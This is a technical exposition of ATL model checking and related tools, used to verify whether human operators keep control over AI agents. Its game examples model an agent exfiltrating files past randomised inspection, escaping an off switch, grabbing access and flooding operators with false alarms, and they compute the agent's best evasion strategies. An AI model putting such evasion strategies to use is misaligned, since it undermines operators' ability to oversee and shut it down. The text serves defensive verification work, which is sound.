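The last formula means that the operator can always keep the agent from gaining the power to stay on forever. A check that assumes perfect information may overestimate what both players can enforce, so it could wrongly find the formula true by overestimating the operator or false by overestimating the agent.

We can make a "true" answer reliable by giving the operator limited sight and the agent full sight. More generally, a coalition gets limited sight if it is inside an even number of negations and full sight if it is inside an odd number. The part of a formula before an implication arrow counts as negated. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski use a version of ATL with separate symbols for the two kinds of ability, so one formula can contain both.

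Alur and colleagues avoid some difficulties by restricting the formulas. They require each player in a coalition to see every proposition in its goal, along with everything visible to any player mentioned in that goal. This would allow the last formula in the table only if the operator saw everything the agent sees, which would exclude many of the cases where oversight is hardest.

### Bounding the answer from both sides

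When an exact check is too slow or impossible, a checker can look for upper and lower bounds on what a coalition can do. Assuming perfect information gives the upper bound, because a coalition that cannot reach its goal with perfect information cannot reach it with less. The lower bound requires a test that succeeds only if a suitable uniform strategy exists.

Running the usual ATL algorithm with a controllable predecessor that allows only uniform moves is not a reliable test for a uniform strategy. It can succeed when no such strategy exists and fail when one does. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) found that this method was much faster than an exact check, but its answers showed no correlation with the correct ones on the formulas tested.

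Jamroga and colleagues show that a small change gives a valid lower bound for a single player and a goal Fφ. The checker starts with the states where the player *knows* that φ is true. It then adds a whole group of states that the player can't tell apart if one move leads from every state in the group into the current set, whatever the other players do. The checker assigns a single move to each group it adds, so the resulting strategy is uniform.

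In the program-review example, neither approving nor rejecting is right for both safe and harmful changes, so the group containing them never joins the set. The lower bound gives "no" and the upper bound gives "yes", so the two bounds do not settle the question.

Now suppose the operator can inspect a change first, and the next state visibly records the result. The checker adds the state "found safe" because approving is the correct action there, and the state "found harmful" because rejecting is. It then adds the original group, since inspecting always leads to one of these two states. Both bounds now give "yes", so the operator can enforce F right.

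With two or more players, this method no longer gives a valid lower bound. States that look alike to one player may look different to another, so moves that work for separate groups of states may not fit together into one joint strategy. Jamroga and colleagues solve this by changing the one-step operation to treat passing between look-alike states as part of the same step. They tested the resulting bounds on the card game bridge.

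A lower bound can still miss a real ability. The man in the pub has a strategy for getting home to his wife, but the method doesn't find it because he will lose track of the situation on the way. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) uses upper and lower bounds together and treats the result as inconclusive when they disagree. In its experiments, the two bounds always agreed.

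## Chance, resources and limits on strategies

In plain ATL, a coalition can enforce a goal only if it has a strategy under which the goal holds on every possible run. An agent that would break out of a sandbox in 99.9% of attempts therefore counts as unable to break out. If a modeller adds nature as a player to decide chance events, plain ATL treats nature as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. Plain ATL also assumes that moves use no resources and that strategies can be arbitrarily complex. Extensions of ATL relax each of these assumptions.

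### Enforcing a goal with a given probability

In a stochastic game, each combination of moves determines a probability distribution over next states. Players may also randomise, so a strategy gives a probability for each available move after each history. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥q[φ], which are true if coalition A has a joint strategy under which φ holds with probability at least q, whatever strategies the other players follow.

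Suppose an agent in a sandbox wants to send a file out. At each step it tries channel A or channel B, and in the same step the operator inspects one of the two. Inspection always blocks the file. Without inspection, A lets the file through with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. The game has two states, *in* and *out*. After a failed attempt it stays at *in*, and it never leaves *out*. The chance of success at each step is:

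| | Operator inspects A | Operator inspects B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agent tries B | 0.3 | 0 |

If only one step remains, the agent's best strategy is to try A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The file then gets out with probability 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2 if the operator inspects A, and 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 if the operator inspects B. The operator can keep this probability from exceeding 0.2 by inspecting A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so the value of the one-step game is 0.2.

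If two steps remain, a failed first attempt still leaves a chance of 0.2. Each entry s in the table becomes s + (1 − s) × 0.2, and the value rises to 0.36. After n steps it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

| Steps allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.488 | 0.893 | 0.999 |

Without a limit on the number of steps, the value is 1. In plain ATL, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F out is still false because in some runs every attempt fails, although those runs together have probability zero if the agent plays well.

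PRISM-games 3.0, a tool developed by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, applies the same method to larger games. It starts by giving the value 1 to every state that satisfies the goal and 0 to the rest. In each round, it builds a table like the one above for each state that doesn't satisfy the goal, using the previous round's values, and solves it by linear programming. The method resembles the growing set for F in plain ATL, except that each state has a number instead of being in or out of the set.

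The result is exact for a goal with a step limit. Otherwise the values only approach the answer, and the tool stops when they barely change between rounds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that this rule doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of reaching its goal at each step, and the tool stopped once values changed by less than one part in a million, it would stop at about 0.5, although the true value is 1. A preliminary search of the game graph can find states whose value is exactly 0 or 1, which would solve this case, but it doesn't help with values in between.

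Randomising also helps in matching pennies, where neither player can force a result but each can win with probability 1/2 by tossing the coin. For the goals that PRISM-games checks, the highest probability that a coalition can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other players can limit it. So if the agent cannot guarantee getting the file out with a probability above 0.01, the operator can keep the probability at or below 0.01. In plain ATL, whether the operator can stop the agent has to be checked separately.

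The operator's guarantee holds only if the agent cannot predict which channel the operator will inspect. If it can, the operator does best to inspect A every time, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.3 per step instead of 0.2.

An agent may be unable to succeed with probability 1 even when the value of the game is 1. Suppose the operator can use the off switch only once. At each step, the agent hides or runs while the operator waits or uses the switch. If the agent runs, it escapes if the operator waits and is shut down if the operator uses the switch. If the operator uses the switch while the agent hides, the agent is then free to leave. An agent that runs with probability 0.001 at each step escapes with probability at least 0.999, and smaller probabilities of running bring this arbitrarily close to 1. No strategy guarantees exactly 1, because the operator can wait forever if the agent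 never runs, and can use the switch at any step where the agent might run. PRISM-games compares the value with the threshold, so in games like this it can give the wrong answer when the two are equal.

### Two sets of experiments

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested PRISM-games on models from robotics, finance, computer security and communication networks. The smallest model, of an intrusion detection system, has 75 states, and the largest, of a protocol for sharing a communication channel, has about 3.3 million states and 17.8 million transitions. In one example, the tool can compute the highest probability with which a robot can reach its goal within ten steps without crashing, whatever a second robot does.

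Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, studied the Perun, an 11.5-metre rocket that carries experiments to the edge of space. At each time step the rocket can keep its engine running or disengage it. A state is "good" if the rocket is close enough to its planned position, speed and orientation. The transition probabilities come from counting how often one state followed another in test flights and simulations.

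They built three models: one without probabilities, one with probabilities, and one with probabilities in which the rocket reads its sensors only to the nearest whole number. Each came in four sizes, from 1,102 states with one-second steps to 11,210 states with steps of a tenth of a second. For each probabilistic model, they checked three goals at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. Every check at 0.25 that finished within the four-hour limit came out true. At 0.9, 18 of the 22 checks that finished came out false.

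The model without probabilities gave "true" every time. That would be impossible if chance were an opponent in that model, because a goal that the rocket can force against every chance event has probability 1. Probably the rocket itself could choose between next states that chance decides in the other models. Leaving out probabilities is therefore cautious only if the modeller lets an opponent make the uncertain choices.

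Some results also depended on the length of the time step. One goal required the rocket to be in a good state whenever its engine was disengaged. With perfect information and a threshold of 0.5, the answer was true for one-second steps, false for half-second steps, true for steps of a fifth of a second, and false for the shortest steps. An engineer shouldn't rely on any one of these answers without knowing why they differ.

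### Choosing the threshold

Kurpiewski and colleagues conclude that choosing an appropriate threshold matters in safety-critical work. Even 0.9 would be low for many purposes, since it allows one flight in ten to fail. A designer can put off the choice by using PRISM-games to compute the highest probability of success that can be guaranteed. Results of 0.89 and 0.2 both miss a threshold of 0.9 but call for very different responses.

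The threshold should also account for how many attempts the agent gets. An agent that can cause a breach with probability 0.001 per task has a 63% chance of causing at least one in a thousand independent tasks. To keep the total risk below 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.00001 per task. The time limit matters in the same way. In the sandbox example, the agent needs eleven steps to reach a probability of 0.9.

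A designer doesn't need to estimate how likely the agent is to misbehave, because the formula covers all its strategies. The designer still has to estimate the probabilities of chance events, and a threshold of 0.999 means little if those estimates could be wrong by several percentage points.

Thresholds inside longer formulas are harder to avoid. To check whether the operator keeps a 99% chance of switching the agent off, the checker has to label each state as passing or failing, so a 98.9% chance counts as a complete loss of control. The definition of gaining an option has the same problem. With a 90% threshold, an agent whose chance rises from 89% to 91% gains the option, but one whose chance rises from 10% to 80% doesn't.

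*Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) grades how well a run satisfies a goal, without using probabilities. The five grades for "always *a*" are that *a* holds at every step, at every step from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. A coalition gets the best grade it can guarantee. In the budget game, an agent with one unit can guarantee *a* at least once, and an agent whose unit refills can guarantee it infinitely often. Model checking still takes polynomial time.

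These degrees suit a service that may fail occasionally. They suit an off switch less well, because losing the switch for a single step counts as a mild failure even if the agent uses that step to copy itself elsewhere.

### Strategies within a budget

In resource-bounded ATL, moves can use up resources such as money or computing time. ⟨⟨A, b⟩⟩φ means that coalition A can enforce φ within budget b, which has one number for each resource. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) also allows moves that produce resources. The coalition's net consumption must stay within the budget at every point of the run, so the coalition can produce resources first and use them later, but it cannot exceed the budget and make up the difference afterwards.

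One of their examples has two agents and two resources, which we can call coins and tokens. Agent 1 can turn one token into two coins, and agent 2 can turn one coin into one token. Agent 1 can reach the goal with a move that costs five coins. On its own, agent 1 needs a budget of three coins and one token. If the agents cooperate, one token is enough. Each time both agents make an exchange, they gain one coin, and after four exchanges by agent 1 and three by agent 2, they have the five coins.

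A larger budget never reduces what a coalition can enforce from a given state, because any strategy that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. We can also state directly that extra resources give an agent a new ability:

¬⟨⟨agent, 3⟩⟩F out ∧ ⟨⟨agent, 5⟩⟩F out

The agent cannot escape with a budget of three units but can with five. A designer could find the smallest budget that makes escape possible and give the agent less. This works only if the model includes every way the agent could obtain more units, such as trading with other agents.

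The formula compares two budgets but doesn't describe an agent acquiring resources during a run. Nesting budget formulas doesn't help, because the inner formula starts with its own budget, regardless of what the agent has gained or used so far. A modeller can instead record the agent's balance in the game state, up to some maximum, and use the ATL formula for gaining an option.

In this logic, the budget limits only the coalition. Suppose an agent could raise false alarms until the operator had no time left to review anything. A check of ⟨⟨agent, b⟩⟩F out would miss this attack, because the operator's moves use up no resources in that formula. To catch it, the modeller would have to include the operator's remaining time in the game state.

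### When production makes checking undecidable

A finite budget can only shrink if moves only consume resources, but if moves can also produce them, balances can grow without limit and there are infinitely many combinations of state and balance to check. Model checking is undecidable for several logics of this kind. Alechina and colleagues prove that it is decidable for their logic, though EXPSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

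Their algorithm first checks whether the coalition could enforce the goal with unlimited resources. If so, it searches possible runs, tracking the resources the coalition has left. For a goal such as F out, it stops exploring a run that returns to an earlier state without having gained any resource. If the run returns with more of one resource and no less of any other, the coalition could repeat the loop as often as it liked, so the algorithm treats that resource as unlimited from then on.

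Production alone therefore doesn't make the problem undecidable. Alechina and colleagues attribute the difference between their logic and a similar undecidable one mainly to every player always being able to idle without consuming resources. Once a coalition has achieved F out within its budget, it can idle forever, so the algorithm only needs to find a finite plan. This assumption is wrong for an agent that pays for electricity or server time even while idle.

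Checking can also be decidable if every move reduces the same resource, such as battery charge. The coalition can then make only a limited number of moves, however much it produces of other resources. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simple checking algorithms for several logics under this condition.

### Strategies short enough to follow

A strategy in ATL may be a table with a different move for each of a million states, which no person could follow. In 2019, Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano proposed restricting players to natural strategies, which are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and a move. The player uses the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule applies whenever no earlier one does. The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, and a coalition's complexity is the sum of the complexities of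 its members' strategies.

Take the shutdown game without *grab*, where the operator wants the task done and the system then switched off. Two rules are enough:

1. If the task is done, stop.
2. Otherwise, wait.

The complexity is 2, one for *done* and one for the condition "true" in the last rule. With a limit of 1, the operator must either always stop or always wait, and neither achieves both goals.

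For players who remember the past, conditions can describe patterns in the history, such as "the alarm has gone off and nobody has reset it since".

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) combines natural strategies with a budget that players cannot refill and with graded truth. Its formulas limit both the complexity k and the total cost b of a strategy. A proposition such as "at a safe distance" has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. A coalition formula has the highest degree that the coalition can guarantee within both limits.

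A degree of truth differs from a probability. A degree of 0.9 could mean that a drone always keeps almost the ideal distance, while a probability of 0.9 could mean that it crashes on one flight in ten. Their tool counts a formula as satisfied only where its degree is 1, so the final answer leaves out much of the grading.

For strategies without memory, checking takes polynomial time if k and b are fixed. If k and b are part of the input, checking is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, as it is for ATL with memoryless players and imperfect information. Even a small fixed k can require a lot of computation, because the upper bound on the number of candidate strategies grows exponentially with k². With eight symbols for building conditions, two moves and k = 3, that bound is already above a billion.

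### Is the limit safe for an agent?

Limiting the operator's strategies is cautious. If a checker finds a two-rule strategy for switching the agent off, the operator can learn and practise it, then use it in an emergency. If the checker finds only strategies with thousands of rules, a check in plain ATL still reports that the operator has control, although no human could carry out such a strategy without a computer.

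Limiting the agent's strategies has the opposite effect. Like a limit on memory, it may make the agent appear unable to do something it can do. An AI agent's policy may be a neural network with billions of parameters rather than a short list of rules, and the agent may be able to write and run its own programs.

The measure of complexity also depends on which propositions the modeller includes. Suppose an attack works only when the operator is distracted. If *distracted* is a proposition, the condition has one symbol. Without it, the condition might be a long combination of facts about response times and open windows. The measure would then overstate how complex the strategy is for an agent that recognises distraction directly.

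In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) argue that language models also have bounded reasoning, since they can process only a limited amount of text at once. But that limit can be far larger than the handful of symbols a person can remember, and it doesn't measure the complexity of the policy the network has learned.

Their experiments show that even a fairly small language model can help find strategies well beyond what a person would memorise. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B proposes a natural strategy, and a model checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the language model can try again with feedback. The system gave the right result in 92% of 1,411 test cases. It handled a game with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a complexity limit of 100 in about 200 seconds. An existing exhaustive-search tool timed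 out on a game with 14 states and a complexity limit of 10.

Every strategy the checker accepts is sure to work in the model being checked. But a winning strategy may still exist even if the language model finds none. To show that an agent cannot reach a goal, the designer should therefore use plain ATL without a complexity limit, because if no strategy of any length works, no short one does either.

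A limit on the agent's strategies is still useful for ranking dangers. If an agent can force a breach with a strategy of only one or two rules, it could find and carry out the attack easily, perhaps by accident, so the designer should fix that flaw first. A budget or time limit can also support a claim about what the agent cannot do, provided something outside the agent enforces it, such as a spending cap at the bank or a server that shuts down at a set hour.

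## How large a game the tools can check

Suppose an agent works with twenty files and can hold up to twenty permissions. A model that records only which files it has read and which permissions it holds has forty yes-or-no variables, and therefore 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹². ATL checking takes time proportional to the number of transitions. If the agent and the operator have four moves each, every state has sixteen transitions, for a total of about 1.8 × 10¹³. A checker that processes ten million transitions per second would need about twenty days for a single temporal operator, and storing just one bit per state would take 137 gigabytes. With ten more variables, the same check would take about 57 years.

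Tools try to get around this problem, called state explosion, with symbolic checking, abstraction and bounded checking, but each method involves a trade-off.

### Binary decision diagrams

A symbolic checker describes a set of states by a yes-or-no test on the variables instead of listing the states. A binary decision diagram stores this test as a graph. Each node represents one variable and has one edge for each possible value, and every path ends at "yes" or "no". The variables appear in the same order on every path, and identical parts of the graph are merged. The set of states where the agent holds permission 7 contains half of the trillion states, but its diagram needs only one variable.

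The ATL algorithm can work directly on these diagrams. ATL\*AS, the tool by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, computes the states from which a coalition can force play into a set S as follows:

1. Combine the diagram for the transitions with the diagram for the states outside S. This gives all transitions that lead outside S.
2. Drop the next state. This leaves the pairs of a state and a coalition move that might lead outside S.
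3. Take the remaining pairs, in which the move is safe whatever the other players do.
4. Drop the move. This leaves the states where the coalition has at least one safe move.

Each step handles all states at once, so the time depends on the size of the diagrams, which can be hard to predict. Jamroga and Penczek give the example of a function that is true if x₁ and x₂ are both true, or x₃ and x₄ are both true, and so on. With forty variables, a diagram that tests the two variables in each pair one after the other has forty nodes. One that tests all the odd-numbered variables first has about two million, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of their values. For some functions, every variable order gives a large diagram.

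Čermák (2014), in *A Model Checker for Strategy Logic*, measured the method's performance on the dining cryptographers puzzle, in which a group of cryptographers wants to find out whether one of them or the US National Security Agency paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer paid. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see match, but any cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid.

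With eighteen cryptographers, the model has 4.2 × 10²⁵ possible states, of which about twenty million are reachable. The tool MCMAS took 66 seconds to compute the reachable states, then 0.14 seconds to check a formula in ATL extended with a knowledge operator. The formula means that a cryptographer who didn't pay can learn that a colleague did, but not which one. The times don't rise steadily with the size of the model. Computing the reachable states took 21 seconds for fifteen cryptographers but less than seven for sixteen, although the model with sixteen has twice as many reachable states.

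### Abstraction

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details the modeller considers unimportant. For example, a model could record only whether the agent has read none, some or all of twenty files, which leaves three possibilities instead of the roughly one million that come from tracking each file separately.

The effect of a move may then be unclear. If the agent has read some of the files and reads another, the next state could be "some" or "all". The modeller has to let one side decide, and this choice determines which answers are reliable:

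- If the agent decides, it has at least as much power as in the full game. An outcome that it cannot enforce here is also out of its reach in the full game.
- If the other players decide, the agent has at most as much power as in the full game. An outcome that it can enforce here is also one it can enforce in the full game.

Checking an abstraction may therefore give no answer. If the agent can get access when it decides but not when the others do, the modeller has to split some of the merged states and check again. In the worst case, the modeller has to keep splitting states until the full game is restored.

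### Bounded checking

Bounded checking covers only runs of up to k steps. Jamroga and Penczek explain how a checker can build a Boolean formula that can be made true exactly when some run of this length reaches φ. The checker then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. Modern solvers can often handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. If the solver finds no such values, the checker increases k.

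This is a good way to find a fault. In the shutdown game, one step is enough to find the run in which the agent grabs access while the operator waits. Without *grab*, the solver finds nothing for any k. That doesn't prove access is impossible until k is large enough to cover every reachable state. Jamroga and Penczek use the number of states as a general limit on k, which is a trillion in the forty-variable model.

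The method therefore doesn't prove that something never happens. A search that finds no violation within 50 steps doesn't rule one out at step 51. The basic version also can check only claims that some run exists. To show that an agent can enforce access within k steps, a checker has to consider every possible reply to the agent's moves, and a single run doesn't contain them all.

### What more expressive tools cost

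Mocha and MCMAS both check ATL, and MCMAS also checks statements about what players know. Čermák extended MCMAS into two tools. MCMAS-SLK checks strategy logic, which can express Nash equilibria, for players who have no memory and see only part of the state. MCMAS-SL[1G] checks the one-goal fragment, SL[1G], for players who see the whole state and have perfect recall. This fragment contains ATL*, which no earlier tool known to Čermák could check.

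To compare the languages, Čermák used a scheduler that decides which of several processes may use a shared resource. One requirement is that two processes never use it at the same time. All three languages can express this, but with seven processes and 577 reachable states the times were very different:

| Language | Time to check |
|---|---|
| ATL | less than 0.01 seconds |
| Strategy logic for memoryless players (MCMAS-SLK) | 0.86 seconds |
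| One-goal strategy logic (MCMAS-SL[1G]) | 8,573 seconds |

With eight processes, MCMAS-SL[1G] ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The requirement is just as easy to state in ATL, so the extra time comes entirely from using a more general algorithm. A designer should therefore use the simplest language that can express a requirement.

The ranking of the two newer tools reverses when they check whether the scheduler can keep any process from waiting forever, a requirement ATL cannot express. MCMAS-SLK ran out of memory with more than three processes, while MCMAS-SL[1G] checked six, a model with 257 reachable states, in almost 24 hours.

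Even a game with few states can be too large to check. Čermák used MCMAS-SLK to look for a rule for dividing a cake such that every Nash equilibrium gives the players equal shares. It found one for two players and a cake of two pieces. With three pieces the game has only 29 reachable states, but the checker ran out of memory. It had to represent possible strategies as well as states, and this took 105 yes-or-no variables, 54 of them for the rule. Čermák estimated that a single intermediate diagram would need about 32 gigabytes.

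Čermák also complained that the existing MCMAS code had no tests. A mistake in a checker can make an unsafe system look safe, so designers should confirm any result they rely on with a second tool where possible.

### The ATL\*AS experiments

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli published ATL\*AS in October 2025. It has one checker for infinite runs and two for finite runs, a symbolic one and an explicit one that lists the states individually. In the main experiment, several agents operate a counter, and the tool checks whether a coalition can bring it to its maximum before time runs out.

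The explicit checker slowed sharply beyond 100,000 states and needed over 27 hours for a game with nearly 500,000. The symbolic checker handled more than three million states in under an hour and a half, but just 22 independent yes-or-no variables produce over four million. A counter has a very regular structure, which tends to suit decision diagrams, so a less regular game of the same size could take much longer.

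A second experiment kept the game at about 1,000 states and made the formula longer. The goal was a nested list of n counter values, of the form F p₁ ∧ X(F p₂ ∧ X(F p₃ ∧ …)). The time grew linearly up to n = 11 and exponentially from n = 12 to n = 18. From n = 19 on, the programs that translate the goal into an automaton ran out of resources before the checker could start solving the game. ATL\*AS runs three such programs side by side and uses whichever finishes first. Without this, it would have failed at n = 17.

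The checker for infinite runs was often slower by several orders of magnitude on the same two experiments. It still appears much faster than MCMAS-SL[1G] on the scheduler problem. The last column gives the times that Čermák had measured for MCMAS-SL[1G] in 2014:

| Processes | Reachable states | ATL\*AS (seconds) | MCMAS-SL[1G] (seconds) | MCMAS-SL[1G] in 2014 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
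| 3 | 21 | 1.63 | 3.96 | 6.39 |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 | 234 | 338 |
| 5 | 113 | 6.85 | 4,339 | 6,131 |
| 6 | 257 | 21.40 | 60,851 | 85,977 |

With six processes, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute the difference mainly to smaller automata and a faster algorithm for parity games.

But the two tools may not have checked the same requirement. The original problem requires one scheduler strategy that keeps every process from waiting for ever, whatever the processes do. The formula printed for ATL\*AS instead requires each process to have its own strategy to avoid waiting for ever. That is easy to meet in Čermák's model, because a waiting process can withdraw its request. The printed formula also replaces one large goal with several small ones. For three or more processes, the times for MCMAS-SL[1G] are 30 to 40% below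 those from 2014, which suggests that this tool was still solving the original problem. If ATL\*AS checked the formula as printed, part of its lead comes from checking an easier requirement.

### Attackers, defenders and hidden information

The most realistic test of ATL\*AS is the game in which two defenders with a shared budget protect five servers. An attacker can scan a server for weaknesses, use one to get in, and then gain administrator rights. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker wants to steal data, tamper with files or disable a server. The symbolic finite-run checker took less than an hour for games with more than a million states.

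Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also looked for the smallest budget with which the defenders can protect a server from data theft during a ten-step attack. Real defenders don't see everything the attacker does, but model checking with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable. The model instead gives each defender a suspicion level of 0, 1 or 2 for each server. When a defender inspects a server, six warning signs become visible and the level changes accordingly. The level determines which countermeasures the defender may take there.

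The smallest sufficient budget depends on the rule that turns warning signs into suspicion:

| Rule | Smallest budget |
|---|---|
| Proportional: weigh the signs by danger and scale the total | 10 |
| Aggressive: go straight to level 2 after any critical sign | 12 |
| Conservative: weigh the signs by danger and apply fixed thresholds | 14 |
| Diversity: count how many kinds of sign are present | 14 |

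The suspicion levels stop a defender from taking moves such as wiping a server that shows no sign of attack. They don't make the defender's strategy uniform, because the choice among the permitted moves can still depend on the whole state. For example, a defender could always inspect the server that the attacker has just entered, even if it has observed nothing that points there. The budgets in the table may therefore be too low for real defenders. The findings that smaller budgets fail are more reliable, because seeing less would not help the defenders. The printed formula also refers to only one of the five servers, and protecting all of them at once might take a larger budget.

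### One strategy is enough to prove an ability

In a game with forty states and two moves in each, a player has 2⁴⁰ memoryless strategies, the same as the number of states in the forty-variable model. Finding a winning strategy can be difficult, but testing a proposed one takes only a CTL check of the runs it allows. The check is the same whether the strategy came from an exhaustive search, a guess or a machine-learning system.

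Aruta and colleagues rely on this in their experiments with a language model that proposes strategies. They counted 113 test cases as errors. In 41 of these, the language model proposed a strategy that failed, but the model checker rejected every one, so none led to a false claim of ability. In the other 72, the language model found no strategy, although a plain ATL check had shown that a winning one existed. Some of these 72 may not be errors, because every winning strategy might be longer than the limit allowed. The figures exclude another 51 cases in which the language model's answer was cut off at 8,192 tokens.

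In small games, having a language model guess strategies is slower than exhaustive search. In a game with six states, the method took about 70 seconds and an exhaustive search took less than one. Guessing helps when there are too many strategies to try them all, but the description of the whole game has to fit into the model's prompt, so the method doesn't overcome state explosion.

Machine learning can also find strategies without a model of the game. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) study games with unknown transition probabilities. Each player has a temporal goal and a required probability of achieving it. An automaton tracks the goal during an episode and rewards the player at the end if the goal was met, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise the probability of success.

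After training, Adalat and colleagues fix all the strategies and play new episodes to estimate how often each player succeeds. With n episodes, the true probability lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed frequency with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043. A requirement counts as certified only if the observed frequency minus the margin is at least the required probability.

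They tested eight games, training five times on each, and reported the learning method and player that had done best in an earlier evaluation. These are four of the results, averaged over the five training runs:

| Game | Required probability | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: two hunters keep cooperating | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.957 to 1.000 |
| Pursuit with three players: avoid collisions | 0.8 | 0.969 | 0.926 to 0.998 |
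| Coins: collect one's own coin first | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.460 to 0.546 |
| Commons: collect an apple without being hit | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.774 to 0.860 |

The commons result is inconclusive because its interval extends below 0.8. In the other seven games, the whole interval is above the required probability.

These intervals don't prove that a player can enforce its goal, because they assume the other players also keep to their learned strategies. Adalat and colleagues tested how stable the strategies were by training each player further while the others stayed fixed. The improvements they found totaled less than 0.05 in seven games and 0.206 in the commons game. A limited search can miss a better strategy, so even a result of zero doesn't prove the strategies form an equilibrium. Nash-Q, a learning method that provably converges under certain conditions, finished only on the stag hunt and timed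 out after 96 hours on every other game.

To prove that a player's learned strategy enforces an outcome, we would have to fix that strategy and check it against everything the other players could do. This requires a model of the game and, if the strategy is a neural network, a way to analyse the network.

### Proving that an agent cannot do something

Safety claims are usually that an agent cannot do something, such as access an operator's accounts. Repeatedly failing to find a winning strategy doesn't prove this, because the next attempt might succeed. Adalat and colleagues note that proving no suitable equilibrium exists may require ruling out every candidate, which their method does not attempt.

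The ordinary ATL algorithm can show that no strategy works, but it has to process the whole game, either state by state or symbolically, and state explosion may make that impossible.

If the operator has a strategy that prevents access on every run, the agent cannot enforce access. A designer can look for such a strategy by any method, including machine learning, and then check it like any other winning strategy. The strategy has to work against everything the agent might do, because defeating one attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

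When the agent cannot enforce access, the operator is sure to have a strategy that prevents it only if the game is determined. In the vault game, for example, the guard cannot rule out a lucky guess. A designer who finds no strategy for the operator in a game like this still does not know what the agent can enforce.

With full sight, there is another way to prove that the agent cannot enforce access, and it works even in games that are not determined. We look for a set of states that contains the starting state but no state where the agent has access. For every move the agent can make in the set, the other players must have at least one reply that keeps play inside it. In the shutdown game, the set {s0, s4} is enough, because *stop* leads to s4 whether the agent works or grabs. In matching pennies, the starting state and the two states where the coins differ form such a set, so player 1 cannot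 force a match, although player 2 has no strategy that prevents one. Such a set exists whenever an agent with full sight cannot enforce its goal, because the states that never join the growing set form one.

The stronger claim that the agent never gets access, whatever anyone does, requires that no combination of moves lead out of the set. Such a set can be very large and still have a short description. If no move in the forty-variable model ever grants permission 7, the states where the agent lacks this permission form such a set. A decision diagram can represent these half a trillion states with a single test of whether the agent has the permission. If the diagram for the transitions is small enough to handle, one symbolic step confirms that play never leaves the set.

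## Checking agents that contain neural networks

If an agent's neural network only chooses among moves that the game model already lists, an ATL check doesn't have to analyze the network, because the formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩φ covers every choice it could make. The network matters when its output changes which moves are available, as when a camera system misreads a road sign and the car's control program reacts to the misreading, or when we want to check the agent's actual policy. The checker then has to analyze a function with many learned parameters. The function's inputs are usually real numbers, so the game has infinitely many states.

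### Perception by network, action by rule

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, were the first to join ATL to neural-network verification. In their model, a neural interpreted system, each agent has:

- a private state, such as the climb rate of its aircraft;
- a percept, which is a neural network's report about the surroundings;
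- a rule that lists the allowed moves for each private state and percept;
- a rule that updates the private state after everyone has moved.

The environment has its own state and actions but no neural network. In each round, all agents and the environment act at the same time, their states change, and each network then computes a new percept.

The networks consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), so they leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its inputs can be divided into regions within which the network is a linear function. The rules have to be piecewise linear too.

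With infinitely many states, the growing and shrinking sets of the ATL algorithm may never stop changing. Earlier work by the same group had shown that the problem is undecidable for formulas without a time limit, so Akintunde and colleagues use a language called bounded ATL*. It combines propositions with "and", "or" and two operators:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏφ: coalition A can make φ true after exactly k steps.
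- ⟦A⟧Xᵏφ: coalition A cannot avoid φ after exactly k steps.

Nesting these operators can also express "within k steps". Despite its name, the language cannot put several temporal conditions under one coalition, so it is closer to ATL than to ATL*.

### One step as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver decides whether any values satisfy the whole list. To express y = max(0, x), we can use a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and a constant M that is larger than x can ever be in either direction:

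- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x
- y ≤ Mδ
- y ≤ x + M(1 − δ)

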